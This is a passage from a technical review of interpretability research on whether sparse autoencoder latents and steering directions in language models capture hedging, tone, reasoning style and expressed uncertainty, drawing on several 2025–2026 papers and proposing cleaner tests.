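Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged activations over each sentence and used SAEs with just 5 to 50 latents, trained only on written reasoning. The latents sorted sentences by their function in the reasoning. For one model, 14 of the 15 labels matched labels written by people. Retraining that SAE with different random seeds produced mostly the same latents, with an average match of 93%, compared with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier work. This makes the categories unlikely to be accidents of training. But sentences with the same function often share phrases, so the latents could still be responding to those phrases,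 even though they are stable and have good labels.

### Separating the cue from the property

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this directly in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and *backtracking* (revising a choice after meeting an obstacle). They give "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" as an example of backtracking without the usual cue word, "wait". The word also appears in sentences that involve no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

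They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, as well as ordinary and temporal SAEs, all on the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B. For each SAE and each kind of reasoning, they picked the latent that best distinguished that kind from the others and from general text. They set each latent's activation threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of general text exceeded it. They then had a language model rewrite 100 new passages of each kind in two ways, first removing the cues but keeping the reasoning, then removing the reasoning but keeping cue words.

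The best passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cues, while the ordinary and temporal SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on familiar words, and that an SAE can have a single latent for backtracking.

Results across all five kinds of reasoning are more modest. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages that a latent detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores. A latent that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only one. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, although the temporal SAE had detected the most reasoning in the original passages. Three SAEs trained to rebuild a passage's average activation and predict a neighbouring passage's average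 scored between 59% and 64%. The comparison favours passage-level SAEs like these, because the cue words came from tokens that strongly activated the ordinary and temporal SAEs.

Wang and colleagues also sampled 1,000 random latents from each SAE and classed 34.8% as high-level in one passage-level SAE and 17.2% in the ordinary one. But a high-level latent could be about any stable concept, including a topic such as volcanoes, so the share of latents for tone or style may not have doubled.

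### The same test for hedging

A test for hedging would need sentences of four kinds.

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue word present** | "Perhaps the museum is open" | "Perhaps is a seven-letter word" |
| **Cue word absent** | "The data do not rule it out" | "The museum is open" |

A latent that follows hedging should be active on both sentences in the left-hand column. A latent that follows the word "perhaps" should be active on both sentences in the top row. A hedging latent that is no longer active on "perhaps" because of absorption should be active only on "The data do not rule it out".

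Ordinary text contains too few hedged sentences without cue words, and too few plain sentences with them, to distinguish a latent that tracks hedging from one that tracks the cue words. Suppose 90% of hedged sentences and 5% of plain ones contain a cue word. A latent that detects only cue words would then be right 92.5% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of hedged and plain sentences. Its accuracy would drop to 50% if the set contained equal numbers of hedged sentences with cue words, hedged sentences without them, plain sentences with them and plain sentences without them.

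The cue-only sentences should not all be about vocabulary, since a model might process a word differently when the sentence is about the word itself. Some could use the cue words in other ways that don't express doubt. "Visitors may use the north door" gives permission, "She could swim at three" reports an ability, and "the might of Rome" is about power. Cue-free hedges are harder to define, because some words in the sentence have to express the doubt, and those words, such as "rule out" or "bet the house", could be added to the list of cues. A fair test would fix the list in advance, include the tokens that most activate the latent, and use hedges that contain nothing on the list.

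One could reasonably object to treating cue words as a confound, because some of them help create the property itself. "Wait" often accompanies backtracking, but a writer can change course without it. Adding "perhaps" to "The museum is open", however, turns a plain claim into a hedged one. So if Ma and colleagues ran their insertion test on a hedging latent, an increase in activation could be the correct response. They don't regard language patterns and behaviour as opposites, since words are part of how people express reasoning.

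The two awkward kinds of sentence help settle how far this objection goes. A latent that is active on "The museum may be closed" but not on "Visitors may use the north door" is responding to more than the word "may". If it is also inactive on "The data do not rule it out", it detects hedging correctly but narrowly, and shows only that the model linearly encodes hedging expressed with certain words. A latent that is active on both uses of "may" doesn't show even this narrower property.

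The objection is weaker for some tones than for others. Exclamation marks are arguably part of what makes writing enthusiastic, but hardly any words are sarcastic in themselves. "Oh, great" can be sincere, so a sarcasm latent that responded to it every time would sometimes respond to sincere text.

No one appears to have run this four-way test on an SAE latent for hedging or tone. It would be easy to run on the polite-hedging latent, which already has a label and a fixed encoder. A few hundred sentences of each kind would be enough, as long as some of the hedged sentences were rude.

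## Do labelled latents find tone and hedging in real text?

Jiang and colleagues used labelled latents to analyse thousands of texts. They did not run a four-way test of hedging and its cue words, but several of their experiments concern tone or style. They looked for latents that distinguish one tone from another, grouped texts by how they are written, and searched for texts with a given property. If most labels for abstract properties were badly wrong, these experiments should have gone poorly.

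As in their earlier post, they describe a text by each latent's highest value on any token:

vᵢ = max over t of aᵢ(t)

where aᵢ(t) is the value of latent i on token t. If a hedging latent has the values 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4 on a text of four tokens, the text's value for hedging is 2.1. A long answer that hedges once, equally strongly, also gets 2.1, and so does one that hedges in every sentence. This suits a search for something that may appear only once in a long text, but tone usually depends on how much of the text has it.

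### Comparing texts in different tones

Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary chatbot answers with versions in tones such as casual, sarcastic and safety-conscious. Their paper gives two accounts of how they made these versions. In one, GPT-4o rewrote 500 existing responses in 13 tones. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 500 prompts afresh, with a separate instruction for each of 14 tones. Rewriting should preserve an answer's content, but generating a new answer may change the content along with the tone. For example, the conspiracy theorist instruction was to answer every question with a conspiracy theory, so a latent for conspiracy theories could pick out those answers by topic alone.

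For each tone, they calculated the share of answers in which each latent was active, subtracted its share in the ordinary answers, and took the five latents with the largest differences. GPT-5 compared the labels of these latents with the tone, giving 1 if they meant the same, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were unrelated. The average score was 0.80. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both sets of answers and described the main difference in a sentence, which scored 0.78.

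That gap is too small to matter, because if the average covers 13 tones, changing one tone's rating from "related" to "the same" adds about 0.04. But it is impressive that the latents did as well as GPT-5, since Goodfire wrote the labels without these tones in mind and there were more than 60,000 to choose from. On film descriptions sorted by genre, which depends mostly on topic, the latents scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.90.

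The scoring may have been generous. GPT-5 was told to use the closest match when comparing several items, so one good label out of five may have been enough for full marks. The scoring was also harsh in places. For the "organized" tone, the latent with the largest difference was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". GPT-5 counted this as merely related, but the instruction for this tone was to structure each answer as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label matched what actually changed. Another top latent for this tone had a label about the Qt software framework and other technology terms beginning with Q, presumably because the answers were full of the letter Q. Neither latent would be much use for finding a well-organised essay.

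Other tones had mixed results. The top latent for the casual tone had a label about slang and informal speech, which is right. The top latent for the imaginative tone had a label about groups gathering to share stories, which scored 0. None of the top three labels for the funny tone mentioned humour. They were about young adults' social activities, flirtation and other inappropriate content, and a friendly style of teaching, all of which may well appear in funny answers but also appear in many that aren't funny.

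The same method also works when models aren't told to adopt a tone. Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to ten leading models and looked for latents that were active unusually often in one model's responses. They relabelled the top latents, had a language model turn them into hypotheses, and had another check each response against them. Grok-4, for example, qualified the reliability or objectivity of its information 20 percentage points more often than any of the other models. Of two smaller models they compared, LLaVA-Next was dismissive or sarcastic 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna 7B, the model it was trained from.

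The Grok-4 result is the closest these experiments come to finding hedging in real text. It suggests that latents can lead a researcher to a real difference in how models hedge. It doesn't show that any one label was accurate, because the final check tested a hypothesis that a language model had written from new labels and example texts.

Latents also detected style when very few texts had it. In one test, Jiang and colleagues mixed ten texts into 990 others and looked for pairs of latents with dissimilar labels that were active together more often than chance would predict. They recovered a link between baseball and slang, and one between economics and academic writing. They judged a pair relevant if its labels contained keywords such as "slang" or "formal", so the latents must have had at least roughly the right labels.

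### Grouping texts by how they are written

Clustering is a harder test, because the latents have to put similar texts together without anyone specifying what the groups are. Jiang and colleagues first reduce each text to the set of latents that are active somewhere in it. For two texts with sets A and B, the similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of latents they share divided by the number active in either. If one text activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two out of five, so J is 0.4. An algorithm then groups texts that are similar to one another. To group by tone rather than topic, the researchers keep only latents whose labels resemble phrases about tone, so the result depends on the labels as well as the latents.

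One test used 960 news paragraphs written by a language model. The paragraphs varied in topic, sentiment (positive or negative), time focus (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). The latents grouped the paragraphs by each of these four properties more precisely than dense embeddings did. The dense embeddings mostly grouped them by topic, even when the embeddings came from a model that accepts instructions about what to represent. This is good evidence that the labels help to separate manner from topic, at least when a language model has written each paragraph to fit clearly into one category or another.

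With real text, the clearest success was on 1,000 solutions to grade-school maths problems. Dense embeddings grouped them by what the problems were about, such as money or time. Latents with labels related to step-by-step reasoning grouped them by how the solutions were written:

| Group | Share of solutions matched to the right description |
|---|---|
| Steps introduced by words like "First" and "Then" | 75% |
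| Explanations joined by words like "so" and "since" | 55% |
| More direct solutions | 73% |

A language model produced these figures by assigning each solution to one of the three descriptions, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The topic groups from dense embeddings scored 42%, 94% and 98%, so they were easier to recognise on the whole. But the groups based on latents were barely distinct in the dense embeddings, so the latents captured differences that the embeddings mostly did not.

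The groups may reflect only a handful of words. Two of the three descriptions name the connecting words that define the group ("First", "Then", "so" and "since"), which an ordinary word counter could find. These words do affect the style of a solution, so the grouping isn't wrong, but it isn't evidence that the model represents a style of reasoning apart from its vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with film descriptions. When they used all the latents, the groups included descriptions that began with "A" or "An" and descriptions that began with "The story of".

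They then tried to group the films by how the descriptions portray their characters, with poor results. On the same kind of check, with five groups, the groups based on latents averaged 40% and ranged from 17% to 71%. A score of 17% is no better than choosing one of five descriptions at random. Groups from the instruction-following embeddings averaged 64%, though they still largely reflected genre.

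The failure that bears most directly on tone came when Jiang and colleagues tried to cluster one real collection of tweets by sentiment and another by emotion. The groups did not match the labels that came with the data, and none of the combinations of search phrases and numbers of latents they tried worked. Dense embeddings failed too, although models trained specifically for these tasks do well on them. Their summary of the work for general readers nevertheless gives "positive tone" as an example of a feature that an SAE can extract, next to "dog" and "cat".

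Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how clustering uses latents. Suppose an SAE has ten latents for different kinds of sadness and one for surprise. A tweet about a funeral and a tweet about homesickness could both activate sadness latents but have none in common. Their similarity would then be 0, the same as between a sad tweet and a surprised one. The clustering algorithm might therefore split the sad tweets into several groups, even if all eleven latents were perfectly accurate.

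This explanation is plausible, and it makes the failure only weak evidence against linear encoding, because a linear probe trained on examples of sadness could learn to add up all ten latents. But the failure limits what we can conclude from the success with synthetic news. Clustering worked on the news paragraphs, which were also positive or negative. Tweets are shorter, messier and more likely to be ironic, and these differences may be enough to make the method fail.

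### Searching by property

In the largest experiment, Jiang and colleagues searched six collections of 10,000 texts each, using 30 to 50 queries per collection. They wrote the queries by hand and used a language model to determine which texts matched each one. Each search finds latents with labels similar to the query, uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones and rank the rest, and then scores each text by a weighted sum of its values for the remaining latents. A temperature setting controls how many latents substantially affect the sum.

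The score for a search is its *average precision*. Each relevant text gets a number, which is the share of texts in the ranked list, down to and including that text, that are relevant. The average precision is the mean of these numbers. If a collection has three relevant texts and the search ranks them first, third and sixth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72. A search that ranks all the relevant texts above the others scores 1.

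The strongest baseline used dense embeddings with some help. A language model wrote short phrases that might appear in a matching text, and the search looked for texts whose embeddings were close to those of the phrases. These are the averages over all queries:

| Collection | Dense embeddings | SAE latents | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
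| Written-out reasoning | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The latents did clearly better on three collections, clearly worse on one, and about the same on the Pile and biology abstracts. Combining the two rankings worked better than using either alone everywhere except on reasoning, so each method finds texts that the other misses.

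However, these averages are a poor measure of how well latents find tone, because many of the queries are about content, such as whether an abstract mentions a clinical trial or a story includes time travel. Some are about manner, such as empathy, archaic language and admissions of ignorance, but Jiang and colleagues don't report separate scores for these. They also don't report a score for a query about hedging, although they mention it as something people might want to search for. The nearest query with a score asks for texts in the Pile that contain a disclaimer, a warning or a limitation of liability. Latents raised its average precision from 0.101 to 0.448, but the label of the best-matching latent was about legal boilerplate in contracts, which is very different from hedging such as "I think it's probably open".

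The searches also relied on combining latents. At the lowest temperature they did badly on every collection, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to labels that are imprecise or much narrower than the query. A search for a tone may therefore succeed even if no single label describes it well. Searches of similar texts improved when the researchers relabelled the same latents using the Pile or chatbot conversations, so at least some of the earlier errors came from the labels.

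### Mentioning a property and showing it

For each collection, Jiang and colleagues list the three queries on which latents improved most over dense embeddings and the three on which they did worst. These are extreme cases out of a few hundred, but they suggest where labels help.

| Query | Label of best-matching latent | Dense embeddings | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is stuck in a loop or repeats itself | "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop" | 0.129 | 0.532 |
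| Response mixes languages | "Language switching points in multilingual conversations" | 0.370 | 0.733 |
| Text consists of questions and answers | "Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue" | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Response is brief | "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses" | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| Response keeps up a persona | Model trying to take on or keep a particular identity (paraphrased) | 0.540 | 0.271 |
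| Text is angry or hostile | "Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out" | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| User asks for a joke or other humour | "Discussion or requests for humorous content" | 0.860 | 0.443 |

A text can mention a property without having it. For example, "Please keep your answer short" mentions brevity, while "No." is brief. Dense embeddings tend to confuse the two, but the latents for repetitive loops did much better. They found a recipe that kept listing a quarter cup each of diced tomato and diced onion, and a response that kept repeating titles of albums by Ted Legends. These responses share no vocabulary with each other or with the query, so the latents can't have relied on a few cue words. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that a label for an abstract property can be accurate, though a program that counts repeated phrases might do just as well.

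A query for responses that set out their reasoning step by step had a similar outcome. The top result from dense embeddings included a statement that it would give "the step-by-step reasoning with a chain of thought". The top result from latents began directly with reasoning, though of poor quality, about how many brothers someone called David has.

In the search for brief responses, it was the latents that failed to distinguish text that mentions brevity from text that is brief. The best match was a latent for *instructions* to be brief. In a conversation, these are usually in the user's message, so the latent will seldom be active on the short answer that follows. Goodfire trained its SAE on whole conversations, which contain many requests for a given style as well as text in that style, and a search by label can easily pick a latent for the request.

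Taking the maximum over tokens makes brevity even harder to detect. A latent can respond to a loop at the point where the text repeats itself, but a brief answer has no such point, because its brevity comes from ending early. The same problem could affect blunt or unhedged writing, since a statement is unhedged partly because it lacks certain words. Dense embeddings probably did well on this query because the example phrases for a brief answer are themselves brief.

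The result may also be worse than it looks, because texts in random order score about as high as the share of them that are relevant. If 40% of the responses count as brief, 0.434 is hardly better than chance. The score of 0.532 for loops is very good, because few responses get stuck in a loop.

The angry query failed for a slightly different reason. Its best-matching latent had a label about hostile actions, not hostile language, so the label was again related to the query by topic rather than manner. That label fits a calm news report of a stabbing but not a furious letter about a parking fine.

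These explanations don't cover every failure. The humour query was meant to find users who *ask* for something funny, and the best match's label mentions such requests, yet average precision fell by almost half. Another query was meant to find prompts that pose open-ended philosophical questions. The best match was labelled "Fundamental philosophical or existential questions being posed", which fits the query about as closely as a label could, but the score fell from 0.577 to 0.114. The latent may have been inactive on many philosophical questions, or other latents in the weighted sum may have pulled in irrelevant texts.

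### Weaker results with Gemma

Jiang and colleagues repeated their main checks with SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter model still recovered some of the differences in tone, but the average score was notably lower than with Llama. These SAEs could still group the synthetic news paragraphs, though how well depended on whether the grouping was by topic, sentiment, time or style. The SAE with 65,000 latents did better on tone than one with 16,000.

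In searches, the size of the SAE mattered more than the size of the model. Two SAEs with 16,000 latents performed about equally well, although one was for a model with 2 billion parameters and the other for one with 9 billion. This suggests that the smaller SAEs lacked latents for some of the properties, or lacked labels for them, which would be little evidence of whether the models encode those properties. But Gemma also differed from the Llama set-up in several other ways. The 2-billion-parameter model wasn't trained as a chatbot, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting SAE latents. Any of these differences could have contributed to the weaker results.

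### How latents compare with linear probes

These experiments all compare latents with dense embeddings or with language models that read the texts, but not with a linear probe on the same activations. Leaving out a probe is reasonable when testing a search tool, because users can type a query without first collecting examples. But without one, it is hard to tell why a search failed. If a probe on Llama's layer 50 activations could find brief responses with an average precision of 0.9, brevity would be linearly readable there, and the problem would be the latents or their labels. If the probe also reached only 0.43, brevity might not be linearly encoded at that layer.

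In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on other models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, using 113 classification tasks. Most tasks are about facts or topics, but some involve sentiment, emotion in tweets, hate speech or clickbait. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on up to 128 SAE latents, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with ordinary methods, including a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

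In the basic set-up, which used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on just 2.2% of datasets. They didn't help when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some of the training labels were wrong. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, as in the search experiments, the share rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline access to all the tokens too, with a probe of the form

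[softmax over t of (x_t · q)] · [x_t · v]

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The vector q sets the weight of each token, v measures the property at each token, and the probe sums the weighted measurements. Against this stronger baseline, the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the latents' apparent advantage had come from using the whole text.

The tasks also turned up latents that tracked properties their labels didn't mention. One distinguished clickbait from other headlines with an AUC of 0.967. (The *AUC* is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) Its label was about events and items in particular places, although clickbait is largely a matter of style. Another latent separated short texts from long ones perfectly, but its label was about mathematical and programming notation. A search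 of the labels for "clickbait" or "brief" would have missed both. So a count of abstract labels can leave out latents that track abstract properties and include latents that don't.

In one case, a latent beat the probe. The latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, in a dataset where a vote among three language models suggested that a quarter of the grammar labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, it was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels. The SAE was trained without those labels, so their errors could not have affected the latent.

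Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested latents chosen by label more directly. They took 500 labels from SAEs for Gemma 2 models and had GPT-4o mini write texts that fitted each one. They added texts that didn't fit, including some that used a related word in a different sense. Then they measured how well several methods could tell the two kinds apart:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
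| Difference-in-means direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The test in the last row should have been easy to pass using labelled latents, because each concept was the label of the latent being tested. But these latents scored far below latents chosen from the same SAE using examples. So in many cases the SAE had a latent that could detect the concept, but it wasn't the one with that label.

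The linear methods did best, which is some evidence for linear encoding, but word counts came close. GPT-4o mini was told to work each concept into its text, and this seems to have left many words that give the concept away. An AUC of 0.94 on such texts doesn't show that a probe detects much more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also say that the labels are often "skewed towards token-level concepts" and that they miss high-level abstractions. This nearly contradicts the observation that many labels are abstract, although it concerns a different SAE with labels from a different source. Goodfire's labels may be more abstract, or the two groups may have had different labels in mind.

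Steering gave different results. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.239, latents chosen by label scored 0.165, and the linear probe scored only 0.098, although it was one of the best detectors. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

More recent work suggests that these figures understate how well SAEs can perform. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled latents with a new method that uses labelled examples. Steering with these latents came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. Steering with a latent also often produced what its new label described, even when they used only the parts of their method that concern interpretability. This fits the evidence that poor labels, and poor choices of latents based on them, account for some of the failures.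 But they tested steering, and a latent that makes a model write angrily may not be good at finding angry letters.

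## What do direct tests of hedging show?

Researchers can test whether a model linearly encodes hedging without SAE labels, by collecting hedged and plain answers, computing a direction from the activations and steering with it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this for short factual questions and concluded that a single linear feature governs how much doubt a model expresses. The direction clearly affects expressed doubt, but much of its effect is to make models decline to answer, which is not quite the same as hedging.

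### Expressed doubt and actual doubt

A model can sound sure of an answer that it would change if asked again. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish *verbal uncertainty*, the doubt an answer expresses, from *semantic uncertainty*, the model's own doubt about what to say. They define verbal uncertainty as

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener would give the claim P after hearing the utterance U in the context C. Suppose someone asks for the 29th largest city in England. If a listener gives the claim a probability of 0.9 after hearing "Bournemouth" and 0.5 after hearing "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", the two answers have verbal uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5.

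Taken literally, this measures more than hedging. Most listeners would give "The capital of France is Madrid" a probability near 0, so its verbal uncertainty would be near 1, although the sentence contains no hedge. In practice, Ji and colleagues use a language model to rate how certain each answer sounds from its wording alone, which is much closer to what linguists call hedging.

A single number simplifies the confidence an answer conveys. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an answer might convey. For English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%, so small differences in score mean little. A judge model may also score hedges differently than people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that language models assign such words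 substantially different numbers than humans do. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the human ratings used to validate judge models cover only 18 expressions, such as "highly likely" and "about even". These problems matter less here because the method mostly compares answers from the two ends of the scale.

To measure semantic uncertainty (SU), Ji and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares, using the same formula as for a latent's token entropy. Asked when McDonald's had sold a million burgers, Llama 3.1 gave answers that fell into five groups, of sizes 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, for an entropy of 1.42 with natural logarithms. The entropy can range from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all ten have different meanings.

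Semantic uncertainty can also be 0 when a model consistently declines to answer. Llama declined all ten times to say which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, so its semantic uncertainty was 0 although its verbal uncertainty was high.

### From questions to a direction

Ji and colleagues asked the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They told each model to answer in at most one sentence and to hedge if it was unsure. Llama 3.1 70B then scored how uncertain several answers to each question sounded, and the researchers used the average score as the question's verbal uncertainty.

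They labeled the highest-scoring questions "uncertain" and the lowest-scoring ones "certain". They took the model's activations at the last token of each question, before it began its answer. From these, they computed the difference-in-means direction from certain to uncertain questions at each layer and rescaled it to length 1.

Several results suggest that this direction captures something general. In two-dimensional plots, the certain and uncertain questions form separate clusters from the middle layers on, and in the same layers the directions from the three question sets are very similar. Ji and colleagues found that adding the direction to the activations at every token made all three models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. Larger multiples had larger effects. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets, so it is unlikely to reflect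 a quirk of the TriviaQA questions.

The effect on Qwen was much weaker. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the size of Qwen's activations, since adding a vector of length 1 makes less difference to an activation of length 100 than to one of length 10. Scaling the added vector to the typical size of the model's activations would be an easy way to test this explanation.

### Matching the wording to the doubt

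Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make models sound less sure when they were likely to be wrong. They set the strength of the push for each question to

α = SU − VU, with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum

after rescaling semantic uncertainty to run from 0 to 1. If a question has a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, α is 0.7. If the answer already expresses as much doubt as the model has, α is 0 and nothing changes.

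They use the term "confident hallucination" for a wrong answer that expresses little doubt. The table shows averages over the three question sets, before and after the intervention. It includes a larger Llama model that they added for this experiment.

| Model | Confident hallucinations | Correlation of VU and SU | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 0.34 → 0.55 | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
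| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 0.28 → 0.60 | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 0.32 → 0.39 | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 0.60 → 0.76 | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident hallucinations fell by about 30% on average, with a small loss of correct answers. The two kinds of uncertainty also became better aligned, though only slightly in Qwen.

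However, much of the improvement came from the models declining to answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 percentage points, while all wrong answers, hedged or not, fell by 6.7 points. So about two thirds of the net reduction came from declining to answer, and a third from hedging wrong answers. The split was almost the same in Mistral. In Qwen and the larger Llama, hedging accounted for more than half of the reduction.

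A control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B replaced the direction with random vectors of the same size:

| Question set | Before | Random vectors | Direction from TriviaQA | Direction from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 21.6% |

These are again rates of confident hallucination. On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the reduction, so most of it may have come from disturbing the model when it was likely to be wrong. On the other two sets, the direction reduced the rate far more than random vectors did, and the TriviaQA direction worked about as well as one computed from the set itself, which is good evidence for a direction that works across question sets.

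### Hedging or declining to answer?

"I don't know" and "I think it's Bournemouth" both express doubt, but only the second hedges a claim. The judge model scores both kinds of answer on the same scale, and under its instructions they get very different scores. One worked example that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" gets a certainty of 0.6, which is a verbal uncertainty of 0.4, while an answer that avoids the question gets a verbal uncertainty of 1.

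For the intervention, Ji and colleagues put a question in the uncertain set only if its verbal uncertainty was at least 0.9. If the judge followed its examples, the model must have declined to answer nearly all of these questions. The direction would then represent the difference between declining and answering plainly, and few ordinary hedged answers would have been used to calculate it.

Yet steering with the direction does produce hedges. Ji and colleagues give the example of a question about the third river that bounds Manhattan, after the Hudson and the East River. Without steering, the model named the Harlem River without hedging. With α at 0.14, its answer expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem. With α at 1.4, its answer was that it could not verify the name. Hedging and declining may therefore reflect different degrees of doubt on a single scale. But a model that represented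 only the tendency to decline might also hedge under weaker steering.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found directions for declining to answer, or *abstention*. They computed one for questions that lack evidence, one for unsolvable mathematics problems and one for questions with false premises. The *cosine similarities* between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Adding the component that all three directions share made the paper's main models abstain on 88% to 93% of the TriviaQA questions that the models had previously answered.

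This shared direction had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.68 with a direction for refusing harmful requests. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also found overlap in Qwen3 4B. The directions for abstaining on ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests shared a component, and steering with one affected whether the model abstained on the others.

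A hedging direction computed largely from abstentions could easily contain the same component. Lim and colleagues also found that abstention steering doesn't always stop a model from answering. On the question sets used to extract the direction, their Llama model withheld an answer 97% of the time, but their Qwen model did so only 28% of the time. In another 60% of cases, the Qwen model expressed doubt or rejected the premise but still attempted an answer.

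A cleaner hedging direction would come from answers that all make a claim, half of them hedged and half plain. If steering with this direction made the model write "I think it's the Harlem" but never "I can't say", hedging would be separable from abstention. If the model wrote both, there would be a much stronger case that hedging and abstention lie on a single scale of doubt.

### Is one direction enough?

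The separation in the plots doesn't show that a single direction contains all the information about expressed doubt. The two groups of questions would still form separate clusters if the model used one direction for "I think" and another for "I don't know". A better test would compare how well one direction predicts the doubt in new answers with how well a larger set of directions does.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test for a related property, whether an answer is correct. In 11 models, detection was best with 2 to 8 dimensions. Hedging could need fewer dimensions than correctness, but the plots don't rule out several.

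The steering experiments leave a similar gap because they don't test whether removing the direction stops the hedging. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two requirements for saying that one direction controls a behaviour. Adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and removing the activation's component along it should suppress the behaviour. Ji and colleagues add and subtract their direction, but subtracting it isn't the same as removing the component. If an activation projects to 3 on the direction, removing the component leaves 0, while subtracting 5 times the direction leaves −2, which may push the model towards unusual certainty. If the model still hedged with the component at 0, it would have to be using other directions as well.

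"Single" also means one direction per layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ji and colleagues selected layers 15 to 31, each with its own direction. A claim of linear encoding has to specify the layer, and their steering result is weaker evidence for any particular layer than for the model as a whole.

Even a successful removal would not show what the direction represents. The uncertain and certain sets contain different questions, and the uncertain ones are probably about more obscure subjects, so the direction might represent how unfamiliar a subject is. Adding it could then make the model treat the Harlem River as unfamiliar and therefore hedge.

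Itai and colleagues reduce this kind of problem with matched questions, such as one about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Directions from their matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections of questions. But the two questions in this example still differ in how familiar the book is. To isolate hedging, researchers would need to compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer to the same question.

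The test may also be circular, because a judge model both selects the questions and scores the steered answers. If the judge wrongly rated long answers as doubtful, the direction might only make answers longer, and their doubt scores would still rise.

Ji and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they reselected the uncertain questions without the judge. They used a separate embedding model to compare each answer with 50 stock expressions of doubt, such as "I'd have to double-check on that". On Llama 3.1 8B and TriviaQA, adding the resulting direction still increased judged doubt, and subtracting it still reduced judged doubt. They also found similar directions when they used other judge models.

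These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the quirks of one judge. They distinguish hedging from abstention less clearly, because the 50 expressions include "I simply don't know" and "No idea, sorry". The second experiment also still used the judge to score the steered answers.

### Confidence stated as a number

Models can also express doubt by giving a percentage, which is easier to score than a hedge. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied these percentages in models from the same three families. They asked each question with 11 instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they took the mean activation when the model stated more than 75% and subtracted the mean when it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over all the questions.

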